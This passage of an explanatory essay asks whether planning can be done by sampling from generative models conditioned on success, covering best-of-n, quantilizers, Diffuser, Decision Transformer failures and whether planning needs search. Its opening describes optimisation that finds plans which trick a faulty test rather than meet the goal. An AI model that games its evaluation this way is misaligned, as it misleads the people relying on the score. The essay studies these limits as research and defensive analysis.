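| 1 in a trillion | 99.9 per cent |

The same prior and faulty test give almost perfect results for an easy request, but for a very hard one they give almost only plans that trick the test. In the bottom row, a sampler does about as badly as argmax.

Columbia University's language processing course *COMS 4705* also notes that very low probabilities are hard to estimate. The lower rows of the table depend on the ratio between two tiny numbers, and a learned prior could get either of them wrong by a large factor.

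An improbable condition isn't always dangerous, though. Image generators can draw combinations of objects that appear in no training picture by putting familiar parts together. The danger depends on whether honest ways of meeting the condition remain much more common than ways of fooling the test. One participant in the dispute expected that conditioning on very unlikely events would mostly produce nonsense, while another thought that a more capable system might bring about large and reliable effects in the world. Both outcomes are consistent with the table, depending on the two shares.

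### Selecting from a few samples

Best-of-n selection draws n plans from the prior, scores them and keeps the best. With n = 1 it is plain sampling, and as n grows it approaches argmax over every plan the prior allows. A commuter who uses it takes the back road whenever that route is among the draws, which happens 5 per cent of the time with five draws, 63 per cent with 100 and 99 per cent with 500.

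Best-of-n can pick a plan only if it is among the n draws, so the chance of picking it is at most n times its prior probability. This is why the first method in the essay example is safe. Picking the best of five samples makes the one-word essay at most five times as likely as in a single draw, which is still extremely unlikely. The bound also shows a weakness in the counterexample, which compares an argmax over a very large set of plans with an argmax over a very small one. Neither is pure conditional sampling. MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) classes best-of-n as a search method, along with beam search and Monte Carlo tree search.

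The sampling method closest to best-of-n is the one the robot used when it drew sequences until one worked. *Conditioning*, a chapter of an online textbook on probabilistic models, calls this rejection sampling. A rejection sampler keeps drawing until a plan meets a fixed standard, which may take a very long time, while best-of-n stops after n draws and returns the best-scoring plan even if all n are bad.

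Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, proposed in 2016, builds the limit into its definition. It is a conditional sampler that sets its threshold by rank rather than by score. It ranks plans by utility, keeps the best ones until they make up a chosen fraction q of the prior probability, and samples from those in proportion to their prior probabilities. With q = 0.1, the back road and the train make up exactly the commuter's top tenth, so the commuter takes the train nine times in ten, the same result as conditioning on a utility of at least 1.

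No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. So if the harms that the utility function leaves out can't be negative, their expected size is at most 1/q times what it would be under the prior, or ten times when q = 0.1. Taylor proved that no other rule with this guarantee achieves a higher expected utility. The guarantee helps little when q is one in a billion, for the reason the table shows, or when the prior itself is harmful.

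*Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests using a language model as the prior. The prompt describes a good person who is about to attempt the task, and the program draws 1/q answers and returns the one with the highest score. More draws make the program more capable and less safe, and a single draw just imitates the person in the prompt. That person may be less good than they believe, since such a person also fits the prompt. This method is best-of-n sampling, and its results differ from a true quantilizer's. With ten draws, the commuter would still take the main road 35 per cent of the time, because all ten draws would be that route.

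### Beam search over recorded behaviour

Researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning have built planners that combine sampling with selection, and their results show what each part contributes. Janner, Li and Levine described the Trajectory Transformer in *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem* (2021). It learns from a fixed set of recorded sequences of states, actions and rewards, and predicts the next element much as a language model predicts the next token.

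To choose an action, the program uses beam search. With a beam width of ten, it holds ten partial sequences, extends each in several ways, keeps the ten best results and repeats. If it ranks sequences by their probability, the robot imitates the behaviour in the recordings. If it also uses a goal state as evidence, it searches for the most likely sequence that fits that goal. To maximise reward, it ranks sequences by predicted reward instead.

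Janner, Li and Levine warn that searching for reward in this way can be myopic. Fetching a key earns no reward by itself, so a beam search that ranks sequences by the reward so far won't favor those that begin with it. As *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, the system therefore also learns to estimate the reward still to come and uses this in the search. The survey contrasts this with the Decision Transformer, which takes a desired total reward as an input and doesn't use beam search.

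The search is close to best-of-n applied at every step, since the model generates continuations and the search selects among them by estimated reward. *Deep Generative Models for Decision-Making and Control* (2023) describes the search as biasing samples towards high cumulative reward, and reports that it was competitive with the best earlier methods for learning from fixed recordings. The system shows that a good planner can be built on a sequence model, but because it includes an explicit search, its success doesn't show that sampling alone would have been enough.

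### Denoising a whole plan

Janner and colleagues wanted Diffuser to need no separate optimiser because of the optimiser's curse. When engineers attach a powerful optimiser to a learned model of the world, the optimiser finds plans that score well because of the model's mistakes. These plans often look more like adversarial examples (inputs built to fool a network) than good trajectories.

When the goal is a reward, Diffuser uses a second network, which predicts a trajectory's total reward. At each stage of denoising, the first network produces a slightly cleaner trajectory, and the program shifts it a little in the direction that raises the predicted reward. The program then adds a little fresh noise and sets the first state to match the robot's actual position. When denoising ends, the robot performs the first action and the process starts again. A number α sets how strongly the predicted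 reward affects each shift. When α is zero, the program samples from the prior, and as α rises, the trajectories score better but become less realistic. The method only approximates sampling from the trajectory posterior, because exact sampling is intractable.

Each stage of denoising only makes neighbouring steps fit together, but many stages in succession can make the whole plan coherent. Diffuser can combine parts of plans from its data into new plans. For example, after training only on straight-line trajectories, it could produce V-shaped ones by joining two lines where they crossed.

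The maze results are the best evidence that planning can be done by sampling. In the mazes, Diffuser used only a fixed start and goal, without reward guidance. On a scale where 100 matches a reference expert, it averaged 119.5, compared with 47.0 for IQL, the best of the methods that learn without a model of the world. MPPI, a conventional optimiser, scored 16.2 even though it used the maze's true dynamics. When the goal moved to a random place in each trial, Diffuser scored 129.4 without retraining, while IQL fell to 16.9. On block-stacking tasks, where 100 means perfect execution, Diffuser averaged 54.4 and the better of the two other methods averaged 8.1.

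On standard tests of simulated running and hopping, where reward guidance did matter, the methods scored about the same. Diffuser averaged 77.5, the Trajectory Transformer 78.9, and CQL, a method without a world model, 77.6.

Janner and colleagues also tried using Diffuser as an ordinary model of the world and letting conventional optimisers such as MPPI choose the actions, but this did no better than random. They conclude that Diffuser's strength comes from combining modelling with planning, not from more accurate predictions. The experiment confirms that sampling from a model and optimising against it can have very different results. It doesn't prove that the optimiser's curse caused the difference, because MPPI also did badly in the mazes, where its model had no errors to exploit.

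Diffuser was slow because each plan took many denoising steps. It could use a tenth as many steps, with little loss in performance, by starting from the previous plan instead of pure noise.

Later planners moved in both directions. Decision Diffuser, from late 2022, came closer to pure conditional sampling by dropping the separate reward predictor. Its diffusion model takes the desired return or constraint as an input and generates only states, and another network infers the actions that connect them. *What Makes a Good Diffusion Planner for Decision Making?* (2025) tested more than 6,000 trained diffusion models and found that sampling plans without guidance and then selecting one can work better than guided sampling, which supports best-of-n. Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion, also from 2025, treats partly denoised plans as branches of a tree, evaluates them and uses more computation on the promising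 ones.

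## Why conditioning on success can recommend the wrong action

A program can calculate every conditional probability correctly and still recommend a worse action than one it rejects. One reason is that conditioning on a good outcome also conditions on the luck that helped produce it. The other is that the calculation assumes later actions will be drawn from the prior, even when the program will choose those actions itself and choose better ones. Researchers have studied both problems mainly in the Decision Transformer, a system that takes a desired total reward as an input.

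### Asking for a high return

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses sequence prediction in place of the usual reinforcement learning algorithms. It represents each recorded trajectory as a repeating series of return-to-go, state and action. The return-to-go is the total reward from that step to the end of the recording, so it is known only in hindsight. A transformer, the kind of network behind language models, is then trained to predict each action from the items before it. Nothing in this training marks an action as good or bad. The network learns what the recorded agents did when they went on to collect a given total, such as 10 points or 90.

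To use the network, an operator supplies the starting state and a desired return, such as an expert's score. The network outputs an action, and a program carries it out. The program then subtracts the resulting reward from the desired return, gives the network the updated return and the new state, and repeats.

The idea works surprisingly well. One demonstration involved finding the shortest path through a graph, with a reward of −1 for every step spent away from the goal. The training data contained only random walks, yet the model produced optimal paths when given the highest possible return as its target at each node. On simulated running, hopping and walking, where a score of 100 matches an expert, the Decision Transformer averaged 74.7, compared with 63.9 for CQL and 46.4 for a network that copied the recordings without a target. It was comparable to CQL on three of four Atari games,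 but scored 15.4 to CQL's 104.2 on the fourth, Qbert.

Chen and colleagues also tried copying only the highest-scoring trajectories in the recordings. On most tasks, the Decision Transformer did about as well as this method with its best cutoff. The filter keeps trajectories that ended well, whatever the reason.

### A lottery and a certain 90

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, work out what such a model learns from unlimited data. If β is the policy of the recorded agents and g is the requested return, the model's policy is

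$$\pi(a \mid s, g) = \beta(a \mid s)\, \frac{P(g \mid s, a)}{P(g \mid s)}.$$

This also uses Bayes' rule, but conditions on the return instead of the invented success event. An action gains probability if it makes g more likely than the other actions do, even if g remains unlikely.

One of their examples, with the payoffs multiplied by 100, is a choice between a sure 90 and a lottery that pays 100 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing. Suppose that 1,000 recorded agents split evenly between the two. About 50 of the 500 lottery players win 100, and the other 500 agents each receive 90. Every recording that ends with 100 begins with the lottery, so a model conditioned on a return of 100 always picks the lottery, even though it is worth only 10 on average. Conditioning on 100 excludes the roughly 450 players who won nothing. More data would not help, because the model already fits the recordings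 accurately.

The model did what the operator asked, since the lottery is the only way to get 100, and a request for 90 would have produced the certain 90. But to know to request 90, the operator has to know in advance that it is the best achievable average, which is much of what a planner is supposed to find out.

In another of their examples, no requested outcome makes the model reliably choose the better action. One slot machine pays out 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, but the recorded agents used the better machine on only one play in ten. In 1,000 plays, the better machine therefore produces 90 wins from 100 plays, and the worse one produces 90 wins from 900. A model conditioned on winning chooses each machine half the time and wins half its games, when it could win 90 per cent of them. Conditioning on a win would rule out the worse machine only if it never paid out.

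Replacing the target with the exponential of the reward doesn't solve the problem either. If the two options are equally common beforehand, their probabilities are proportional to the average of exp(payoff), which is about 2,200 times as high for the lottery. Dividing the payoffs by a temperature above 1 can help, but the probability of the certain 90 peaks at about 85 per cent, when the temperature is about 23. As the temperature falls below that, the chance of winning 100 comes to dominate, and as it rises, the choice becomes nearly random.

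### Experiments with luck

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) tested this problem on three tasks in *You Can't Count on Luck*. In the simplest, one action always gives a reward of 1, and the other two are gambles that lose on average. One of these gambles averages −2.5 but gives a reward of 1 half the time. When the recorded agents choose at random, a model conditioned on a return of 1 takes this gamble a third of the time, so its average return is −0.17. The other tasks were Connect Four and a simplified version of the game 2048, in which new tiles appear at random. The Connect Four opponent sometimes neglected the rightmost column, and some of the recorded players always used that column, so their success depended partly on the opponent's lapses.

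The table shows each method's best average return, where 1 is the most any policy could achieve. ESPER is the fix that Paster and colleagues propose.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The Decision Transformer's Connect Four score is uncertain, because the paper's text gives its best average as 0.2, or a win rate of 60 per cent. ESPER is ahead on either figure, but the Decision Transformer beats CQL only on the higher one. In the game 2048, the Decision Transformer did no better when trained on all five million recorded steps than on 5 per cent of them. These tasks were built to expose the weakness. Paster and colleagues argue that it doesn't show up on the usual benchmarks because they involve little or no chance.

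ESPER first sorts the trajectories into groups. It trains the grouping so that knowing a trajectory's group doesn't help a second network predict what the environment will do next. Winning and losing lottery tickets must then share a group, since separating them would reveal the result of the draw. The groups must also help predict the agents' actions, which stops the program from putting everything into one group. ESPER then replaces each trajectory's return with the average for its group, 10 for the lottery and 90 for the alternative, and trains the model as before. The highest return an operator can now request is 90, and requesting it leads to the right action.

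Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues take a similar approach in *Dichotomy of Control* (2022). In their example, one action has a 1 per cent chance of a reward of 100 and the other always gives 10, so the average rewards are 1 and 10. Their model conditions on a learned code that summarises the future, instead of on a return. They require the code to have no mutual information with rewards and next states, given the history, so it may describe what the agent will do but not how lucky it will be. They prove that the return predicted for each code then equals the return the policy earns, if the data match the environment and training is perfect.

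They tested this on the two slot machines with 1,000 plays. The better machine paid with probability 1 − p, and the recorded agents chose it with probability p. For every p from 0.1 to 0.5, ordinary conditioning gave the two machines equal probability, while the repaired method matched the best possible policy. On FrozenLake, a slippery grid, the methods performed similarly when the recorded agents were good. When 70 per cent of the recorded actions were random, the Decision Transformer was hardly better than plain copying, while the repaired method did reasonably well.

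However, the repaired method chooses its code by best-of-n selection over descriptions of behaviour, rather than by conditioning. The program samples many codes, estimates the average return of each and uses the one with the highest estimate.

### Averaging over chance, maximising over choices

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues explain the failure by showing that researchers have used "planning as inference" to mean several different calculations. The example of the four-step robot whose key slips half the time and whose lock sticks half the time shows how these calculations differ.

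| Type of inference | What it calculates for the robot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal, with random actions | Chance of success if every action is random | 0.03 |
| Most probable explanation | Chance of the likeliest successful course of events | 0.25 |
| Marginal MAP | Chance of success with the best fixed sequence | 0.375 |
| Planning | Chance of success with the best policy | 0.5 |
| Marginal, without a prior over actions | Sum of the chances of success of all 81 sequences | 2.5 |

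The most probable explanation, or MAP inference, finds the most likely combination of actions and events. For the robot, that is the one in which the key and the lock both work the first time, with probability 1/2 × 1/2. It ignores other ways the same actions might succeed. Marginal MAP adds up the probabilities of all the ways they might succeed, but it must fix the actions beforehand, so only planning lets the robot respond to a slip.

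Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues prove that marginal MAP never gives a higher value than planning, and that neither the most probable explanation nor marginal inference with random actions gives a higher value than marginal MAP. The sum in the last row is never lower than the planning value. Marginal MAP is therefore the closest lower bound among the common types of inference, but it is also the hardest to calculate, even in small problems where planning is easy. When the effects of actions are certain, the most probable explanation, marginal MAP and planning all give the same value. This helps explain why researchers could use one name for different types of inference without much harm.

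The paper derives all of these types from one optimisation problem, which combines a score with a bonus for uncertainty. In marginal inference, the bonus covers uncertainty about both the next state and the action. In planning, it covers the next state given the action, but not the action itself. For a yes-or-no goal, this leads to the backward rule

$$V_t(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, V_{t+1}(s'),$$

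where $V_t(s)$ is the chance of success from state s. The sum averages over what the world may do, and the maximum picks the best action. Conditioning on success would instead average over the actions, using their prior probabilities. The rule is ordinary value iteration, so a sceptic can say that calling it inference only gives planning a new name. A defender can answer that the most probable explanation also contains a maximum, and everyone accepts that as inference. The choice of name doesn't affect the main result: once outcomes are uncertain, sampling from the trajectory posterior is a different calculation from planning.

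When the goal is a score, even planning inference can choose the lottery. The general formula maximises the average of exp(λ × reward), and with λ = 1 the lottery wins for the same reason as before. The formula becomes ordinary expected reward only as λ approaches zero. The exponential is therefore a separate cause of the lottery error, since it favours risky options even when a program chooses its actions by maximising.

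Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues compared the types of inference on 5,000 small random problems. When outcomes were very uncertain, an approximate version of planning inference did better than exact versions of all the other types. When outcomes were nearly certain, exact marginal MAP and the most probable explanation did better than the approximation. In another problem, an agent could make its surroundings more predictable by giving up some reward. A planner based on marginal MAP did so because it couldn't plan to react to what happened, and it earned 0.33. The planning method could plan to react, so it kept the reward and earned 1. On six sets of problems from a 2011 planning competition, the planning method clearly did better than the marginal MAP planner only on the two most random sets. The other four involved little chance.

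### The mountain race

Incoherence can arise even when the effect of every action is certain. In an example from Karwowski and Douglas, a runner in a mountain race chooses between a ridge trail and a forest trail, each of which then forks. On the ridge, one fork leads quickly to the finish and the other into a chasm. In the forest, both forks lead to the finish, but so slowly that the runner succeeds with probability only 3/4. The prior gives each direction probability 1/2 at every fork.

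A random runner succeeds half the time on the ridge and three quarters of the time in the forest. Conditioning on success weights the trails in proportion to these chances, so the conditioned runner takes the ridge with probability 0.40. But a conditioned runner who takes the ridge conditions on success again at the fork and always avoids the chasm, so it would be certain to succeed if it always took the ridge. Because it takes the forest 60 per cent of the time, its chance of success is only 0.85, though this is still better than the random runner's 0.625.

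The conditioned policy gives the action that most often leads to success if later choices come from the prior. But a planner makes the later choices itself, so it needs the action that leads to success given those choices, and the gap between the two is called incoherence.

Sampling complete plans would not help. Among successful random runners, 40 per cent took the ridge, so drawing a whole route from the trajectory posterior gives the ridge the same probability as drawing one step at a time. Argmax helps only if applied to whole routes. The forest's 0.60 is split equally between two routes, so the most probable successful route is the ridge with the correct fork, at 0.40. But choosing the most probable first step leads into the forest.

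The concept comes from *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024), which describes a similar game with cards. Playing three diamonds in a row always wins, and starting with a heart wins half the time. Yet only a third of the random players who win began with a diamond. In general, conditioning avoids strategies that need several good moves in a row. If the ridge required ten correct turns instead of one, the runner would take it only about once in 770 races, even though it would make every turn correctly when it did. Douglas and colleagues point out that a larger model or more data of the same kind can't correct this, because the model's predictions about the recorded agents are already accurate.

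Incoherence does less harm when the goal is yes-or-no and actions have certain outcomes, because every sampled plan then succeeds. Karwowski and Douglas also note a resemblance to experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, who found that deep reinforcement learning tends to succeed when the best actions for a random player are also the best for an expert, and to fail otherwise. The resemblance suggests that the gap matters outside toy examples, but Karwowski and Douglas did not test this.

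### Retraining on its own actions

One remedy for a model that assumes the wrong later choices is to train it on the right ones. The runner can record its own races, train on those recordings and condition on success again. The ridge now has a prior probability of 0.40 and always succeeds, while the forest has 0.60 and succeeds three quarters of the time. The weights are therefore 0.40 and 0.45, and the probability of taking the ridge rises to 0.47. Another round raises it to 0.54. Each round multiplies the odds in favour of the ridge by 4/3, and the probability passes 0.99 after 19 rounds, counting the original conditioning as the first. If the ridge required ten correct turns, the runner would need 25 rounds to prefer it.

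Karwowski and Douglas specify that the new training data include failures as well as successes. Conditioning then raises the probability of good actions without changing the model's estimate of how likely each outcome is after a given action. If the model were trained only on winning lottery tickets, it would learn that tickets always win.

Theorems guarantee that no round of this process lowers the policy's return and that the sequence of policies converges. If the original prior gives every action some probability in every state, the policies converge to an optimal one, which for a yes-or-no reward is the policy with the highest chance of success. The guarantee of optimality fails if the prior rules out a necessary action.

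Another theorem makes the link with temperature exact when each action's outcome is certain. In that case, 2, 4 or 8 rounds of conditioning give the same policy as multiplying every reward by 2, 4 or 8 and conditioning once. In the race, the forest's 3/4 chance of success corresponds to a reward of log(3/4). Multiplying this reward by k turns the forest's weight into (3/4)ᵏ, which eventually falls below the ridge's weight. The ridge's weight stays at 1/2 because it reflects how hard the ridge is for a random runner, which doesn't depend on k. When outcomes are uncertain, the two methods can give different policies. In the paper's counterexample, they give slightly different probabilities for the same action, 25/61 and 7/17.

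A coherent policy also may not be optimal. Karwowski and Douglas call a policy coherent if it chooses actions according to the returns it will itself earn, but such a policy may still choose among actions at random. A runner who takes each trail in proportion to its true chance of success, which is 1 for the ridge and 3/4 for the other trail, is coherent but takes the ridge only 57 per cent of the time. A program can find this policy in two passes, settling the last choice before the first. The paper identifies the general procedure as soft value iteration, with later actions drawn from the policy instead of the prior.

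Douglas and colleagues tested retraining using noughts and crosses. They trained a small model on all 255,168 possible games, conditioned it on winning against a random opponent, and then trained it further on its own games. With a win worth 1 and a draw worth 1/2, its average score when moving first rose from 0.71 to 0.82 after one round and 0.83 after two. When moving second, it rose from 0.62 to 0.68 and stayed there. The gap between the conditioned and unconditioned models did not shrink steadily, though the theory guarantees that only in the limit. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that retraining improves play than that incoherence was holding the model back.

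Retraining also solves the slot machine problem. Each round multiplies the odds in favour of the better machine by nine, so the odds start at 1 to 9 in the recordings, become even after one round, and reach 9 to 1 after two. Retraining doesn't solve the lottery problem as long as success means a return of 100, because the lottery has the highest chance of that return. Solving it requires changing the goal from a particular return to a high average return.

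### Stitching pieces of trajectories together

A conditioned model can also fail because no single recording shows the whole plan. Suppose one set of robots starts without the key. Half of them fetch it, but none opens the door. A second set starts with the key in the gripper and always opens the door and walks through. Together, the recordings show every step from fetching the key to reaching the far side. Combining them into one plan is called stitching.

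Value iteration does this easily, because the second set shows that holding the key can lead to success and the first shows that fetching the key leads to holding it. A model trained to predict actions from the final outcome of each recording has no successful example that starts without the key, so in its data the probability of fetching the key, given success from that state, is zero divided by zero. The model may still predict the right action, but its training does not ensure that it will.

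Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that return-conditioned models can't stitch in general, even with infinite data. They also give an example in which stitching is possible in principle but needs an enormous amount of data. The better of two branches gives a reward of 1 for an action that the recorded agents take one time in ten, and the worse branch gives 1/2 for an action they take half the time. Modest returns are more common on the worse branch, so requesting a modest return makes the model more likely to take that branch. Only requesting a return above half the number of steps makes it more likely to take the better one. With 20 steps, fewer than one recording in 20 billion has such a return. Dynamic programming, the family of methods that includes value iteration, needs only examples of the individual steps.

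In their tests on recorded data, dynamic programming did much better in mazes that required combining partial routes, while conditioned models did well on a robotic hand task with a few good human demonstrations. *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning* (2025) trained models only on mediocre trajectories. Two purely supervised models never exceeded the best return in the data, but a model that also learned action values by Q-learning, a form of dynamic programming, exceeded it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists stitching, or combining parts of different trajectories, as the central limitation of the Decision Transformer.

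The failure comes from learning the link between actions and final outcomes directly from whole recordings. If a program instead used the recordings to learn what each action does, it could calculate backward messages through the state in which the robot holds the key, and conditioning on success would recommend fetching. Diffuser could also join pieces of different trajectories. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) attributes the failure to the direction of prediction, on the grounds that models that predict forward can't combine pieces backward from the goal, but this goes too far as an objection to conditioning itself.

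Engineers have tried to supply the missing step at different points. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning with $Q$-Conditioned Maximization* (2025) extends a supervised method by estimating the probability of reaching the goal and maximising that estimate. *NEEDLEWORK* (2026) stitches robot recordings together before training begins. It searches for short action sequences that could connect one recording to another, uses a learned model to check that each sequence leads where it should, and adds those that pass to the training data.

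### Whether the repairs bring planning back in

Defenders of the equivalence can reply that all these failures come from using the wrong distribution. A model of what mediocre or lucky agents did is a poor model of plans given goals, and a properly trained model would recommend the ridge and the certain 90.

Some of the corrections are causal. Douglas and colleagues describe a trader who can tell whether a stock will rise or fall and always trades accordingly. A model trained on the trades but not on the trader's information learns that every purchase leads to a profit. When the model buys at random, it still predicts a profit, because it treats its own purchase as evidence of information it doesn't have. Ortega and colleagues, who analysed this error in 2021, proposed training that treats the model's own actions as interventions, which provide no evidence about the hidden facts. This training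 requires an expert who can see those facts, but retraining doesn't. In a test with a 15-switch padlock, where the last five switches of the code were unpredictable, retraining reduced a measure of the model's false confidence from 1.39 to 0.18. The model's success rate rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent, because correcting false confidence doesn't supply the missing code.

The theorems support the defenders on the main point. Under the stated conditions, a sufficiently retrained model gives nearly all its probability to optimal actions, so a sample from it is as good as a planner's output. But the distribution now comes from repeatedly trying actions, finding out which ones succeed and making those more likely, rather than from conditioning a record of behaviour on success. This is in effect a search spread over many rounds of training. Yang and colleagues' method instead searches when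 the model is used, by comparing codes on their estimated returns.

Retraining over many rounds depends on an evaluation of outcomes that plain conditioning on the original recordings doesn't include. A defender may fairly point out that within a single round the retrained runner only samples and imitates, and never compares two routes. The comparison happens because successful routes take up a larger share of what it imitates.

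Where the evaluation happens matters in practice when the problem changes. Suppose the organisers swap the two forks on the ridge. A program that works backward from the finish needs only the new map. The retrained runner still takes the old fork, which now leads into the chasm, because its training reduced the probability of the other fork to zero. If it conditions on success again, it will take the forest every time and never rediscover the ridge. To avoid this, its training would have to cover many maps and give it the current one as an input.

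## Whether planning requires search

The retrained runner takes the right trail without comparing it with the other one. To many people, that is the reason not to call it planning. Their argument has two premises:

- Planning means comparing possible futures.
- A single pass through a trained network, in which numbers flow through its layers once from input to output, compares no futures.

If planning requires comparing possible futures, and a single pass through a network doesn't compare them, then a network that answers in a single pass doesn't plan. The argument also applies to language models, which take one pass per token, because sampling a token doesn't compare futures either.

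The premise that planning requires comparing futures suits chess better than some other puzzles. In Lights Out, pressing one of 25 lamps switches that lamp and its neighbours, and the goal is to turn them all off. There are about 34 million sets of lamps one could press. But the order of presses doesn't matter and pressing a lamp twice has no effect, so a solver can write down 25 equations and solve them by elimination. This gives a plan for any pattern that has one, without producing any plan that the solver then rejects. Most people would call this planning. A defender of the premise can answer that the equations describe the effect of every press, so the solver has taken account of the possible futures without listing them. That is fair, but taking account of futures is a much weaker requirement than comparing them, and it is no longer obvious that a network fails to meet it.

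A single pass through a neural network can compare moves. A network for the game of Go outputs a probability for each of 362 possible moves, and a program can play the most probable one. Finding out whether the network has worked out where each move leads requires studying its inner workings, where researchers have found some evidence of look-ahead.

### More time to think

Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed a report on AI risk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, compared two versions of AlphaGo. One uses Monte Carlo tree search to simulate where moves lead, and the other plays whatever move its network outputs. Garfinkel thought that only the first version was planning, even if the second played as well as a person.

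In a strict sense, planning requires that more thinking can improve a decision, even when the planner learns nothing new. A chess player who sees an obvious move can imagine the replies to it and may find a better move. The network on its own has no setting that makes it run a longer computation, so its decision can't improve in this way.

Carlsmith preferred a looser sense of planning, in which an agent plans if something like simulation happens and helps to determine the output in the right way. A network could in principle do this within its layers. Garfinkel accepted this under a minimal enough definition of planning, but doubted that eight layers could do a meaningful amount of it. Carlsmith agreed that it would be hard for shallow networks.

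Carlsmith at first read the strict sense as also requiring that an agent facing the same problem twice do better the second time because of its earlier thinking. People often do, but a program that discards its search tree after every move would not, and Garfinkel's own example of a planner was AlphaGo with tree search. The strict sense is more plausible if it concerns only the decision at hand.

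| | Strict: more time can improve the decision | Loose: something like simulation shapes the output |
|---|---|---|
| A beginner at chess imagining replies | Yes | Yes |
| An opening played from memory | No | No |
| A network trained to copy a tree search | No | Depends on what its layers compute |
| One draw from a goal-conditioned model | No | Depends on what its layers compute |
| The best of n draws | Yes, by drawing more | Yes, if the scoring works out where each plan leads |

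The beginner plans in both senses and still loses to the network, so neither sense measures skill. The memorised opening may rest on centuries of other people's analysis, but the player reciting it does none until the opponent does something unexpected. Unlike the memorised opening, the network that copies a search can handle positions it has never seen, but this does not show that it simulates anything.

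Suppose two players spend three seconds on the same calculation and choose the same move for the same reasons, but only one of them could have used a fourth second. The strict sense counts only that player as planning, which is awkward because the fourth second never happened. Carlsmith made the related point that a system is a greater safety concern if it gets more capable when someone turns up its search depth, but that concern is separate from whether the system plans.

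An older essay, *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?*, connects the strict sense to the design of language models, though its author warned in 2023 that it may no longer reflect their views. Someone who can't find the error in a line of code can keep looking until they see it, while a network with a fixed number of layers has to stop after the last one. This limit applies to each pass. A language model that writes out intermediate steps gets another pass with every token, and if the extra steps improve its answers, the whole process plans in the strict sense even though no single pass does.

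### Doing the search in advance

Beren Millidge, who also worked on the comparison between active inference and control, describes the difference between the two AlphaGos as one between direct and amortised optimisation. A direct optimiser takes the situation s in front of it and looks for the action with the highest score:

$$a^*(s) = \arg\max_a u(s, a).$$

An amortised optimiser learns from a collection of situations $s_i$ paired with good answers $a_i^*$. Training adjusts the parameters φ of a function $f_\phi$ to make its errors as small as possible:

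$$\phi^* = \arg\min_\phi \sum_i \mathrm{error}\big(f_\phi(s_i),\, a_i^*\big).$$

In a new situation, the system only computes $f_{\phi^*}(s)$. The score u doesn't appear in the training formula, and the system needn't have access to it. A direct optimiser improves with more computation when deciding, while an amortised one improves with more data and training, and its performance on a new problem depends on how well it generalises. Some critics replied that a direct optimiser might also exist inside a network's layers, since nobody knows what design direct optimisation requires. In that case, amortised training would have produced a system that optimises directly.

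The good answers a model learns from often come from search. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, a program trained entirely on games against itself. In the initial training run, its tree search ran 1,600 simulations for each move and usually chose stronger moves than the network had proposed. In a process known as amortised planning, training then changed the network's move probabilities to match those from the search, and the improved network guided the next round of searches.

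*Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* explains why this order makes sense. It's fairly easy to learn what happens when you differentiate both sides of an equation, but much harder to learn to immediately give the first step of a proof for any theorem. The essay suggests that the only practical way to learn such answers may be to explore forwards many times and train on the results, which it compares to AlphaZero.

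Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how far extra training can replace search during play in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method, saved 2,800 versions during training, and played them against one another. On the 9×9 board, Jones also varied the size of the search tree from 1 to 512 positions. Each tenfold increase in training computation reduced the computation needed during play for the same strength by a factor of about 15, until the tree was down to one position.

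At that rate, ten times as much training reduces total compute once playing would otherwise use nearly ten times as much compute as the original training. Jones had expected search during play to require much less compute than training. Jones's suggested explanation is that a search has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to prepare the network for all of them.

The result supports the view that a network can learn what a search would have found. But Jones's networks learned from games in which every move used a 64-position search, so the extra training included much more search. 9×9 Hex is also small enough that a program can learn to play it perfectly in about three hours on one graphics card, so the rate at which training substitutes for search may differ in harder games.

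Jones also found that a program with twice as much computation as its opponent wins about two games in three. The win rate would be the same if each player drew one random number per unit of computation and the highest number won. This is best-of-n selection, and the similarity suggests that players might be choosing from pools of strategies whose size depends on their computation. Jones regards the similarity as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games.

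### Chess without look-ahead

*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known attempt to do without search, a chess program built at Google DeepMind. The researchers took 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that relies on search, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and would have taken one computer about 24 years. They then trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict Stockfish's estimates. The network rates each legal move, and the program plays the one with the highest rating.

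The largest network reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess. It solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles, each of which requires a sequence of correct moves. AlphaZero, with 400 simulations per move, solved 95.6 per cent. Memory can't explain the network's score, because only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions were in the training data.

Whether this is chess without search depends on what counts as search. A position has about 30 legal moves, so the program runs the network about 30 times, once to rate each move, and picks the best. If that counts as search, it is a search one move deep, because the program never works through the opponent's replies.

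Ruoss and colleagues also trained a version that uses a single pass, predicting Stockfish's preferred move directly. Among small networks of 9 million parameters, this version solved 65.7 per cent of a smaller set of puzzles, compared with 83.3 per cent for the version that rates every move. They attribute the gap mainly to data, because each position gives one preferred move but about 30 ratings. When they trained both versions on equal amounts of data, the results largely supported this explanation, so comparing moves may matter less than it seems.

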